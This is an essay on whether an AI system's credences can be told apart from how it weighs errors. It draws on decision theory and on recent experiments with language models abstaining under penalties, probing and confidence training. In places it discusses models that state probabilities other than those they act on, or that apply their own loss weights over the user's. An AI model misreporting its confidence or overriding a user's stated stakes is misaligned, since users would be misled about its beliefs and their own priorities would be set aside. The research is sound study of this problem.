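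Whether a system is capable enough also depends on the problem. A system that can represent the truth about three types of sample may be far too simple to represent the side effects of a new drug, and people are likely to give more capable AI scientists harder questions. Separation depends on the gap between the model's capability and the problem's difficulty, and that gap can stay the same as both increase.

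Separation may take longest to achieve for users who are trying to avoid a rare disaster. Suppose half the batches of a drug have a 0.0001 chance of being toxic and the other half have a 0.0101 chance, and the manufacturer considers releasing a toxic batch 999 times as bad as discarding a safe one. It should release a batch only if the chance of toxicity is below 0.001. If a model gives every batch the average chance, 0.0051, the manufacturer will discard them all, with an expected loss of 0.995 per batch, where discarding a safe batch counts as a loss of 1. If the model distinguishes the two kinds, the manufacturer can release the safer half, which reduces the expected loss to 0.545. But learning this distinction improves the model's Brier score by only 0.00005. A model with limited capacity would improve its score more by learning almost any other distinction, and the developer would be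 unlikely to notice that this one was missing without testing the model at the manufacturer's threshold.

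## Whether behaviour can reveal beliefs and values separately

A manufacturer who tests an AI scientist at its own threshold learns which batches the system will release, but not why. The system may hold a batch back because it thinks the batch is probably toxic, or because it treats releasing a toxic batch as a very serious error. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher who laid much of the groundwork for decision theory in the 1920s, faced this problem when he tried to measure belief. The traditional method was to offer a person bets on a claim and find the lowest odds they would accept. In a passage that Winsberg quotes, Ramsey called the method sound but inexact, because each extra pound is worth slightly less than the last, and because some people enjoy the excitement of betting while others dislike it. He compared the problem to "separating two different co-operating forces". Inferring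 utilities from choices is just as hard, as in Winsberg's example of the shopper and the spider in the Corn Flakes.

### Two agents with the same cut-off

The problem is easiest to see in odds. The odds on a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1. By Bayes' theorem, an agent's odds after seeing the evidence are its prior odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The agent should accept the hypothesis when its odds exceed L_FP / L_FN, and therefore when

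likelihood ratio > (L_FP ÷ L_FN) ÷ prior odds.

Suppose two agents must decide whether to accept that a drug is safe. The cautious agent starts with odds of 1 to 1 that it is safe and treats wrongly accepting as 9 times worse than wrongly rejecting. The skeptical agent starts with odds of 1 to 3 and treats wrongly accepting as 3 times worse. Both accept only when the evidence favors safety by more than 9 to 1.

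| | Cautious agent | Skeptical agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds that the drug is safe | 1 to 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Loss ratio, L_FP : L_FN | 9 | 3 |
| Cut-off with its own losses | 9 | 9 |
| Cut-off with its loss ratio doubled | 18 | 18 |
| Cut-off with equal losses | 1 | 3 |

An observer could watch the two agents judge a thousand such drugs and see the same decision every time, even though their credences differ. If the evidence favors safety by 10 to 1, the cautious agent's credence that the drug is safe is 10/11, or 0.91, and the skeptical agent's is 10/13, or 0.77. A physician with a threshold of 0.9 would use the drug if relying on the cautious agent's credence and withhold it if relying on the skeptical agent's. The difference therefore matters to anyone who follows Jeffrey and combines an agent's credences with their own losses, but not to someone who lets the agent decide.

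Raising the stakes doesn't help if both agents' loss ratios rise in the same proportion. The observer can instead tell both agents to treat the two errors as equally bad, which gives them cut-offs of 1 and 3. But this works only if each agent fully adopts the new losses. Suppose the cautious agent lowers its ratio only from 9 to 3. Its cut-off is then 3, and an observer who assumes that it obeyed fully will wrongly conclude that it started with odds of 1 to 3.

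### What Savage's theorem assumes

Such cases are compatible with Savage's proof that preferences satisfying his axioms fit exactly one probability function. His theorem uses an agent's preferences among a vast range of acts, and this observer has seen only two, accepting and rejecting. Small side bets would reveal more of each agent's preferences. Before seeing any evidence, the cautious agent would swap a ticket that pays a dollar if the drug is toxic for one that pays a dollar if it is safe, while the skeptical agent would want three "safe" tickets for one "toxic" ticket.

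The side bets separate the agents only if a dollar is worth the same to each of them whether or not the drug is safe. Suppose the cautious agent acts for the company that makes the drug. If the drug is safe, the company will be rich, and an extra dollar will be worth a third of what it would be worth if the drug were toxic. The cautious agent will then want three "safe" tickets for one "toxic" ticket, just as the other agent does, and the observer still won't be able to tell them apart.

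Economists call such a utility function *state-dependent*. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that Savage's probability function is unique only if we assume that utilities are not state-dependent, which his axioms don't imply and no choice can test. Without that assumption, infinitely many probability functions fit the same preferences. We can multiply the probability of each state by any positive number, which may differ between states, and divide the utilities in that state by the same number. After we rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, the ranking of acts is unchanged.

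It may not even be clear which prizes have a constant value. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane illustrated this in 1990 with an example about currencies. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dollar will buy 100 yen if the yen rises and 150 if it falls. An agent is indifferent between winning 3,000 yen if the yen rises and 3,000 yen if it falls, so its credence in a rise appears to be 0.5. But 3,000 yen will be worth 30 dollars after a rise and 20 after a fall, so measuring the same bets in dollars gives a credence of 0.4.

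The statistician Herman Rubin found a more general form of the problem in 1947 but did not publish it until 1987, in a paper on "the non-separability of utility from prior". According to *Prior Bayes* (Rubin, 2011), someone who evaluates actions consistently within each possible state must evaluate them under uncertainty by a weighted sum of the utilities for the separate states. Rubin likened an uncertain person to a group of people, one for each state. There is no common scale for comparing how strongly different people feel, so giving a member more votes has the same effect on the group's decisions as giving that member stronger feelings. Each weight in the sum similarly combines a probability with a unit of utility. The cautious agent weights the harm from accepting a toxic drug by 1 × 9 and the skeptical agent by 3 × 3, so their choices reveal the product, 9, but not the two factors.

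Ramsey's own method avoids the assumption that prizes have a constant value. He began with a proposition whose truth the person does not care about for its own sake, such as the result of a coin toss, and used bets on it to measure how much the person valued whole courses of events. In one such course, the drug is safe and the company is rich. An experimenter who knew these utilities could then work out the person's other credences. But the experimenter would have to offer the drug's safety as a prize on a coin toss, and Ramsey imagined someone with the power of the Almighty making such offers.

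State-dependent utilities also weaken the earlier case for honest forecasts. The Brier score rewards honesty only if a point of penalty matters equally to the agent in every state. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 that a drug is safe, but penalties matter to it three times as much if the drug is toxic. It minimizes its expected penalty by reporting 0.25. If it reports 0.25 for many drugs and half of them turn out to be safe, its forecasts are badly calibrated, and a physician can correct them without knowing whether the agent was pessimistic or reported probabilities below its credence. This solves much of the practical problem when there is a long record of similar cases, but not for a new hypothesis in an unfamiliar field, which has no such record.

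### Agents that may not be rational

All of this assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split an agent's *policy*, which specifies what it does in every situation, into two parts. The *reward function* represents what the agent wants, and the *planner* turns those wants into actions, with whatever biases the agent has. Even an observer who knows the entire policy can't rule out any reward function, because for each one there is some planner that would produce the same behaviour.

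Three of their constructions show how strange the alternatives can be. An AI scientist that accepts a drug only on evidence stronger than 9 to 1 may want nothing and follow a fixed routine. It may instead value each action it takes for its own sake and always choose the one it values most, or detest each of those actions and always choose the one it detests most.

Preferring simple explanations is not enough to identify the realistic account of an agent's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Some implausible pairs are among the simplest because they need little beyond the policy itself, whereas a realistic account also has to specify which mistakes the agent is prone to. Reversing both parts of the realistic account adds very little to the program, but it turns an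 agent that tries to help patients into one that wants to poison them and is extremely bad at it. Program length depends on the programming language, and these claims apply to "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined precisely.

Whatever policy an assistant follows after observing such an agent, some reward function compatible with the observations makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst one available. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which no observation of behavior can supply. They infer that people share such assumptions, because people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. The same assumptions may not suit a trained system, whose mistakes may not resemble human ones.

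Their theorem covers everything an observer could learn from a system's policy, but nothing else. Two systems can have the same policy but different internal workings, so examining those workings may provide evidence that behaviour does not. Asking a system for a probability only produces more behaviour, and an observer still has to assume that the answer expresses the credence that guides the system's decisions.

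### What rerunning an AI system adds

The method of stipulated losses is much easier to apply to an AI system than to a person, who remembers having judged the same drug before. A researcher can start the system afresh, give it identical evidence and change only the stakes, or ask for a probability in one run and a decision in another. However, the system still has to adopt the losses it is given.

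*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that, under this kind of assumption, an observer can recover an agent's beliefs about its environment from its policy alone. The observer gives the agent many goals and notes which of two sub-goals it pursues each time. For example, an agent might have to plan ten runs of an assay and aim for either "at most *k* positives" or "more than *k*". If it thinks each run has a 0.3 chance of being positive, it will choose "more than *k*" when *k* is 2 and "at most *k*" when *k* is 3. These choices show that its probability is between about 0.26 and 0.36. With a hundred runs the range would be only about 0.01 wide, while a single run would show only whether the probability was above or below one half.

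The theorem similarly gives only a trivial bound for agents that can achieve no more than one-step goals, and the bound tightens as the sequences of goals lengthen. It also requires the agent to perform within a stated margin of an optimal one, which an agent that cared about something other than the goal might not do. The original proof covered deterministic agents that could see the whole state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that act partly at random or see only part of the state. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on what past behaviour can reveal about an agent's conduct in new environments, assuming that a world model guides the agent.

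A language model may not adopt a goal just because someone states it. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked four models from 2025 to diagnose patients. Each model could say that the patient had a disease, say that the patient did not, or defer. The same decision can fit different losses depending on how probable the model thinks the disease is, so the researchers asked for that probability in a separate run. They then estimated the losses for false positives, false negatives and deferrals that best explained each model's decisions, allowing for some randomness in its choices.

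The costs estimated from the models' choices accounted for 61 to 82 percent of the decisions, depending on the model. The costs the models reported when asked about their priorities accounted for only 24 to 60 percent. A system's description of its values is therefore a poor substitute for an estimate from its choices. When the researchers told the models which costs to use, the costs implied by their choices usually moved in the right direction, but often stopped short, overshot or moved the wrong way.

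Yamin and colleagues also tested the effect of adding a probability to the prompt. In one version they gave a model back the figure it had produced in the separate run. This should have added no information, but the model deferred less and its implied costs changed substantially. They conclude that a prompt aimed at beliefs can also change a model's effective preferences. However, the model may have relied on a different probability, or none, when it first made the diagnosis, and begun to use the stated figure only when it appeared in the prompt. The apparent change in costs would then be partly a change in belief.

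Yamin and colleagues checked how sensitive their estimates were to errors in the stated probabilities. Random errors of about 10 percent changed the typical cost ratio by no more than 2.5 percent. Random errors tend to cancel, however, so this result does not show that the estimates are robust to a consistent bias. If the odds a model states are always three times those it acts on, the estimated cost ratio will be wrong by a factor of about three. An observer who mistook the skeptical agent for the cautious one would be wrong by about the same factor.

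*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) makes a similar assumption to estimate risk aversion. It treats a model's stated chances of success as its beliefs, and finds that the model's decisions about which contracts to take are approximately rational given those beliefs. But if a model states a 0.6 chance of success and declines a contract that pays 1 for success and loses 1 for failure, it could be risk-averse or it could be acting on a probability below 0.5. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests the assumption directly by checking whether a model's decisions carry information about a patient's diagnosis that its stated probability leaves out. It finds that they do, though the extra information is fairly small for the strongest models.

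Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, avoid relying on any single answer. They put 16 differently worded questions about each case to a range of models, covering kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. Their statistical model assigns each case one hidden number, *z*, between 0 and 1, and assumes that the chance of choosing a given action depends on it:

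logit P(action) = *a* + *b* × logit(*z*),

where the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, and *a* and *b* may differ from one decision to another. For the most capable models, a value of *z* estimated from one kind of answer predicted the other kind well. The predictions put the outcomes in the right order 80 to 95 percent of the time. Allowing each case two hidden numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

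This is good evidence that something like a single degree of belief lies behind many of a capable model's answers, but it doesn't by itself determine where that belief sits on the scale from 0 to 1. If every value of logit(*z*) rises by log 3 and every *a* falls by *b* × log 3, the formula predicts the same decisions. The cautious agent and the skeptical one differ in this way. Smolin and Wilder fix the scale by assuming that the probabilities a model states are centered on *z*. They found that stated probabilities measure *z* relatively well, especially in capable models. But a model that always tripled its odds before stating them could pass the same test.

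### What researchers find inside the models

A language model processes text through layers of artificial neurons, whose activations researchers can record. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of these activations, fitted to predict something such as how much the model prefers an outcome. *Utility Engineering* (2025) fitted utilities to models' choices between pairs of outcomes and found that linear probes could predict these utilities, more accurately in larger models. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found a direction in the activations of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B that predicts which of two tasks the model will choose. Activation along this direction changes when the model's evaluation of a task changes, and adding to it ("steering") changes the model's choices. Steering provides stronger evidence than prediction alone because it shows that the direction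 can influence what the model does.

A representation of preference may still contain beliefs. *Utility Engineering* reports that models' utility for "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" is roughly the average of their utilities for individual candidates, weighted by probability. If a model came to expect a different Democratic candidate, its utility for a Democratic victory could change even if its utility for each candidate stayed the same. A probe that tracked this utility perfectly would track both credences and preferences.

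When the reward for success never varies, a model's expected reward can be impossible to distinguish from its confidence. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies "value neurons", whose activations predict how much reward the model can expect from its current state, and uses the same neurons to predict the model's confidence before it writes an answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing, the expected reward equals the probability of being right. At a credence of 0.6, both are 0.6. To tell them apart, a researcher could double the points for a right answer. A neuron that tracked expected reward should then move from 0.6 to 1.2, while one that tracked probability should stay at 0.6.

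Finding separate directions for probability and value would not prove that the model uses them separately. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that the directions best for reading out a trait such as truthfulness steer behaviour only weakly. Their cosine similarity with the benchmark steering direction was between 0.25 and 0.46, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. A direction may also mean different things in different tasks. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) found traces of irrational betting in the activations of two small models, but the kind of irrationality that was easiest to read changed with the task. The paper treats these traces as weak signals for monitoring rather than accurate predictors.

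A probe can also fail to remove the ambiguity. Suppose one researcher labels each case with the cautious agent's log odds, and another uses the skeptical agent's. The labels differ by log 3 in every case. A linear probe can account for a constant difference by changing its intercept, so both researchers will find the same direction and accuracy, and neither will learn which labels are right.

Steering is a better test if the researcher checks more than one kind of response. Tripling the cautious agent's odds would lower its cut-off from 9 to 3, and so would reducing its loss ratio from 9 to 3. But a change in belief should also change the agent's stated probability and its other decisions about the same drug, such as how much antidote to stock, even though those decisions involve different losses. A change only in how the agent weighs errors in the first decision should not affect its stated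 probability or those other decisions.

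## Whether language models keep their beliefs apart from the stakes

A language model has to weigh how bad an error would be even when it answers a single question, because it can usually say "I don't know" instead. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the model believes. The grading therefore sets the evidential threshold for answering at zero.

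Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks. Nine grade every response as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth can give partial credit, but may still rate an abstention below a fair answer that contains falsehoods. A model that abstains whenever it is unsure will therefore rank below an otherwise identical model that always guesses. Developers who train for a high ranking will favor guessing without having decided that errors are harmless.

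### Explicit confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the loss in the question itself. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with credence *c* in its answer then has an expected score from answering of

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*c* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

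which is positive exactly when *c* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point, and a model with a credence of 0.7 should answer, because it expects to gain 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If *t* is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. The same model would then expect 0.7 − 2.7 = −2 and should abstain, while a model with a credence of 0.95 would expect 0.5 and should answer. Setting *t* at 0 gives ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

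Ideally, the penalty for a wrong answer would match the harm it does, but Kalai and colleagues think this is impractical because the harm depends on the application and the users. Jeffrey refused for the same reason to assign a single level of harm to mistakenly accepting a hypothesis. One model can be best at every confidence target if the prompt states the target. Otherwise, a model that guesses more often will do better under some penalties, and one that abstains more often will do better under others.

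Separability in use requires a model's threshold to move with the penalty while its stated probability stays the same, and a model could do either without the other. For example, it might report 0.7 at every penalty and answer every time. A second model might do neither, reporting 0.7 when the penalty is low and 0.3 when it is high, and answering whenever the reported probability is above 0.5. This model would make the right decision in both of the cases above, but a user who applied a strict threshold to its 0.3 would count the harm of an error twice.

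### Whether the threshold moves

In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) kept the questions fixed and varied the points for right and wrong answers. They used four-option questions from medical licensing exams, from a test covering 57 subjects, and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 8, a model should answer only if its credence is above 8/9. When a right answer earns 8 and a wrong one loses 1, the threshold falls to 1/9, so even a random guess is worth making.

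In the most extreme setting, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could never help. Yet the models refused only 6 to 42 percent of GPQA questions. When Wu and colleagues offered the same payoffs in a pure gamble among four options, with no question to answer, the models refused 93 to 99 percent of the time, so they could handle the payoffs themselves. They seem to have trouble answering a question, judging the answer and weighing the payoffs all at once.

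The scores support this explanation. Wu and colleagues scaled them so that answering every question correctly scores 1 and refusing every question scores 0. On GPQA, with −8 for an error, six models averaged −3.66 when the prompt did not mention the payoffs and −3.47 when it did. A single prompt that listed the steps of the decision gave −3.43. Splitting the work into three separate calls raised the average to −1.31. The model answered the question without seeing the payoffs in the first call, estimated its confidence in the second, and decided whether to submit the answer in the third.

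This is close to Jeffrey's division of labor, except that different calls to one model replace the scientist and the user. It also helped two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. But all eight models still scored below zero on GPQA at this penalty, so each would have done better by declining every question. Some of the remaining errors were in the decision step. In two sampled outputs, a model was 0.95 confident and faced the −8 penalty. In one, it calculated an expected gain of 0.55 and answered. In the other, it declined without calculating, remarking that the possible loss was larger than the possible gain.

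*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) includes a prompt meant to keep the stakes from influencing a model's beliefs. The prompt instructs the model to settle on a probability before calculating the expected value of each option.

Newer models have not clearly done better at adjusting to penalties. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, with penalties for wrong answers ranging from 0.1 to 100 points. Over that range, the confidence needed to justify answering rises from about 0.09 to 0.99. The questions came from GPQA, a set of grade-school math problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder benchmark. The models answered almost every question at every penalty.

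On Humanity's Last Exam, when the penalty for a wrong answer was 10 or more, GPT-5-mini made the decision that followed from its stated confidence only 26 percent of the time. Its average confidence was 0.67, but a penalty of 10 justifies answering only when confidence is at least 0.91. When Wang and colleagues instead applied the correct threshold to the model's stated confidence, the average loss fell from 0.537 to 0.087, measured in points divided by one plus the penalty.

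The wording of the prompt does not seem to explain the result. The basic version asked for the model's "best answer", which discourages abstaining, but the results hardly changed when a second version told models to use their confidence to decide and to abstain if it was too low.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found a much clearer response. They first recorded the probability each of four models gave its chosen answer to 1,000 factual questions, with no option to abstain. They then asked the same questions again, telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeded a stated percentage, which they varied from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. The models abstained more often as the percentage rose, and the confidence recorded earlier predicted which questions a model would skip.

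The models did not follow the instruction exactly. Kumaran and colleagues estimated how many points of instructed threshold offset one point of a model's confidence, a number that would be 1 if the model followed the instruction exactly. Inverting their estimates shows how far a model raised its own cut-off when the instructed threshold rose by ten points.

| Model | Threshold points offset by one point of confidence | Rise in the model's cut-off per ten points |
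|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | 5.6 |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | 9.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | 15.2 |

GPT-4o was also far too cautious overall. According to the fitted model, when the instructed threshold was 50 percent, GPT-4o was as likely to answer as to abstain only when its confidence reached about 82 percent. A user could correct for this bias, but would have to measure it separately for each model. These cut-offs depend on the confidence scale the researchers chose, for the reasons discussed in the previous section.

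The switch from abstaining to answering was gradual, which is less of a problem. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* allows for agents that choose partly at random, as long as they are more likely to choose an option when its expected utility is higher. Such an agent can have well-defined beliefs even though it sometimes makes the worse choice.

Kumaran and colleagues' sample probably makes language models look more responsive than they usually are. The original prompt had almost no effect on Gemma, so the researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstentions at the highest threshold. They also left out a Llama model that had abstained on only 4 percent of questions in an earlier phase. A user who writes one prompt without testing alternatives may get results closer to Wang and colleagues'.

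The two experiments also used different prompts. Kumaran and colleagues stated the threshold and told the models to estimate their confidence first, while Wang and colleagues stated a penalty and left the models to work out the threshold. Running both prompts on the same models and questions would show how much of the disagreement comes from that extra step.

*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the model a utility function and uses tasks for which the correct posterior is known. This design could help researchers tell whether a bad decision came from a wrong belief or from a failure to use a sound belief properly.

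More capable models also seem better at keeping their beliefs apart from the stakes. Smolin and Wilder described each decision in several equivalent ways and compared the thresholds that models were told to use with the thresholds their decisions implied. In weaker models, such as Gemma 3 4B, the implied threshold changed with the description. This effect was largely absent in the strongest models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, and more capable models came closer to stating a probability and applying the given threshold to it. This is the best evidence so far that thresholds can move as they should, though even these models' decisions did not exactly match what their stated probabilities and the given threshold implied.

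### Whether the stated probability stays still

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the models' stated confidence changed with the penalty. The confidence and its calibration hardly changed on any of the three benchmarks, so any added caution did not come from the models reporting lower confidence.

This result is weaker support for separation than it appears. The curves show averages, so confidence could have risen on some questions and fallen on others. More importantly, the penalty had little effect on anything these models did, so their confidence may have stayed the same only because the penalty barely affected them at all. A model whose decisions respond strongly to the penalty would provide a more demanding test, because only then is it clear that the penalty affects the model.

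Kumaran and colleagues' experiment comes closer to this, since their models did respond. They found that once a model had seen the threshold instruction, the probability it put on its best answer reflected that instruction. This probably wasn't a change of belief, because abstaining was one of five possible outputs whose probabilities had to add up to 1. If a strict threshold led a model to put 0.7 on abstaining, the four real answers had to share the remaining 0.3, however sure the model was about which of them was right. The researchers therefore used the confidence they had recorded before offering the option to abstain.

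They also steered Gemma's activations to make it more or less confident, which changed its abstention rate from 66.5 percent at one extreme to 7 percent at the other. They attributed about 67 percent of the effect to changes in confidence and 26 percent to changes in the rule connecting confidence to abstention. If confidence and the rule were fully separate, changing confidence alone would have left the rule unchanged. But the researchers built the steering direction by comparing cases where the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with cases where it did not, so the direction may already have included some willingness to abstain.

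It may be unclear which number is the model's credence. Kumaran and colleagues also asked each model to rate its confidence in words. These ratings correlated only weakly with the probabilities from the model's output (about 0.3 to 0.4), and each measure helped predict abstentions even when the other was known. Smolin and Wilder, by contrast, found that one hidden number was enough for the most capable models. The two studies used different models and tasks, so both findings may be right. But a single probability from an older model may reflect only part of what guides its decisions.

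Small changes in wording may also affect a model's advice. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) keeps the scenario and its probability fixed but describes that probability as either a chance of gain or a chance of loss. This kind of change can alter people's judgments, and the paper cites studies that report related effects in language models, including in negotiations and risky choices. A user who says a treatment has a 10 percent chance of failure might get different advice from one who says it has a 90 percent chance of success. The evidence and the losses are the same in both cases, so the difference in advice wouldn't be a proper response to the stakes.

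These experiments varied points, thresholds and wording, but not the severity of the harm. They don't show whether a model would state a lower probability that a vaccine is clean if it learned that the patients were children. Wu and colleagues leave open how models behave when a prompt describes a risk, such as a patient's other illnesses, in words instead of giving a score.

Testing this would take care, because a detail that makes an error worse may also be evidence about how likely the error is. Children may react differently to a drug, so a lower probability that it is safe for them could be reasonable. A better test would keep the vaccine, the laboratory results and the definition of "clean" fixed, and change only who will receive the lot. Even a penalty in points may be evidence, because an examiner who deducts 100 points for an error may be more likely to have set a trick question.

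### What training does to confidence

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining should leave a model calibrated in a limited sense, meaning that the total probability it gives to the texts it considers likely should be close to how often such texts occur in the training data. If the two differed greatly, the model could improve its predictions by raising or lowering those probabilities together, and pretraining rewards better prediction. A model calibrated in this way can still make false statements. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to invent at least a fifth of the birthdays it gives.

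After pretraining, developers tune models on people's preferences and on scored tasks. The tuned models' probabilities can be much too extreme. To calibrate GPT-4o's probabilities, Kumaran and colleagues had to divide the log odds by 4.1, which turns a probability of 0.99 into about 0.75 in a choice between two answers. They didn't test GPT-4o before its tuning, so we can't tell from their figure how much of the overconfidence tuning caused.

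Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Katherine Tian and colleagues, which found that in models tuned on human feedback, confidence stated in words was often better calibrated than the underlying probabilities. But stated confidence can be badly wrong on hard questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten models' stated confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of 0.47 to 0.85, depending on the model. On GPQA, the average difference for GPT-5-mini was 0.09. A developer who checks calibration only on questions of ordinary difficulty may misjudge how well calibrated a system will be on new research questions.

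Developers can also train for calibration directly. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, discuss a method called RLCR, which Mehul Damani and colleagues proposed, in which a model gives both an answer and a confidence *c*. Let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. He and colleagues show that the RLCR reward is twice the score that the model would earn by answering at every target up to *c*, added up over all those targets. With their version of the score, which is *y* − *p* for an answer at target *p*, this gives

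2 × (*cy* − *c*²/2) = *y* − (*y* − *c*)².

The reward is therefore one point for a right answer minus a Brier-style penalty for misplaced confidence. As with the Brier score, a model whose answer has a probability *q* of being right maximizes its expected reward by reporting *c* = *q*. That expected reward is *q*², so the model also gains by finding an answer more likely to be right. Because the reward sums over all targets with equal weight, it doesn't commit the model to one threshold.

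Training a model to follow a confidence target in the prompt has proved harder. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used Kalai and colleagues' instruction with a new target for every training example. In theory, a model that maximized the reward would have answered only when its confidence exceeded the stated target, but the trained model's rates of refusal and wrong answers did not change with the target.

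He and colleagues trace the failure to a routine step in the training algorithm. The algorithm samples a group of responses to the same prompt and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It makes responses with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. Suppose half the responses in a group are right and half are wrong. At a target of 0.5, the rewards are 1 and −1, which this step leaves unchanged. At a target of 0.9, the rewards are 1 and −9. Their average is −4 and their standard deviation is 5, so the scores are again 1 and −1.

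The division thus removes the difference between a penalty of 1 and a penalty of 9. The same happens when a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions. The size of the penalty affects training only if a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer as training went on. They also cite work by Michael Bereket and Jure Leskovec, who found that omitting this division reduces overconfidence. The division can therefore affect both how a model weighs errors and how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

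Without the division, the scores in this example are 1 and −1 at the lower target and 5 and −5 at the higher one. The model can now learn the difference, but the highest targets may dominate training and make it unstable. He and colleagues therefore multiply all rewards at a target *p* by (1 − *p*)^*b*. This leaves an ideal agent's threshold unchanged, just as doubling both losses does, but it greatly affected what the model learned. The model never learned to tell the targets apart when *b* was fixed at 1. It did learn to when *b* was fixed at 0, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. He and colleagues got the best overall accuracy by raising *b* gradually from 0 to 1.

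Their smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, abstained on about 19 percent of questions at a target of 0.1 and about 49 percent at a target of 0.9. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 percent. The model's threshold for answering clearly moved with the target, but its accuracy at the higher target was well short of 90 percent.

The improvement also depended on the subject. He and colleagues measured how far a model's accuracy fell below the target, averaged over ten targets from 0 to 0.9, so the worst possible result is 0.45. Their larger model had no shortfall on grade-school math. On SimpleQA-Verified, which asks for obscure facts, its shortfall was 0.368, compared with 0.372 for a model with ordinary training that ignored the target. The model had learned to follow targets by training on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, but this training hardly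 helped on the subjects it knew least about.

The training hardly changed the models' ability to answer questions. When they had to answer every question, the larger model was right 52.4 percent of the time, compared with 52.3 percent after ordinary training, and the smaller model was right 46.6 percent of the time, compared with 47.1 percent. So for single answers, a developer can train for ability without committing the model to one way of weighing errors. This is evidence against an earlier suggestion, cited by He and colleagues, that a model of limited capacity has to specialize in one attitude to risk.

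The models in He and colleagues' study follow a target when deciding whether to answer, but they don't state a probability, so nobody can check directly whether the target affects their beliefs. A model trained by RLCR does state a probability, and each user can apply a different threshold to it. In He and colleagues' tests, though, the RLCR model reported confidence only in tenths, so a user with a threshold of 0.999 can do very little with a reported confidence of 0.9 or 1.

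### Coherent preferences and the user's losses

*Utility Engineering* argues that language models have coherent value systems that go beyond repeating biases in their training data. Part of its case concerns the *expected utility property*, which a model has if it values a gamble at the average of its own utilities for the possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

A model with this property has preferences that in theory allow its beliefs to be separated from the stakes, at least for the gambles that researchers tried. But the property doesn't show that the model keeps them apart in ordinary use. If the prompt gives the probability, the model only has to use it, which Wu and colleagues' models did well in pure gambles but badly with real questions. When the model has to estimate the probability itself, as with the 2028 election, the fitted utility again combines belief and preference.

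Wording effects are also hard to reconcile with a fixed set of values. An agent with coherent utilities should give the same advice whether someone describes the same probability as a loss or a gain. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that these inconsistencies shrink as models improve, so stronger models may well have more coherent preferences.

Greater coherence would not necessarily help the user. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes Yamin and colleagues' main result as a tendency for models to revert to their own preferences instead of adopting the user's. A model with a firm and consistent view about false positives and false negatives could satisfy every axiom of decision theory and still apply losses other than the user's, while a model with no settled view might accept whatever ratio the user stated.

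At present, a user can separate a model's beliefs from the stakes more reliably by asking for a probability in a run that doesn't mention the stakes, then applying the threshold in ordinary code. On Humanity's Last Exam, this rule improved the results of all ten of Wang and colleagues' models at high penalties. Every model still did slightly or substantially worse than if it had never answered, because its highest confidence levels were not reliable enough. The rule can ensure that the decision to answer takes the user's losses into account, but it can't correct the probability.

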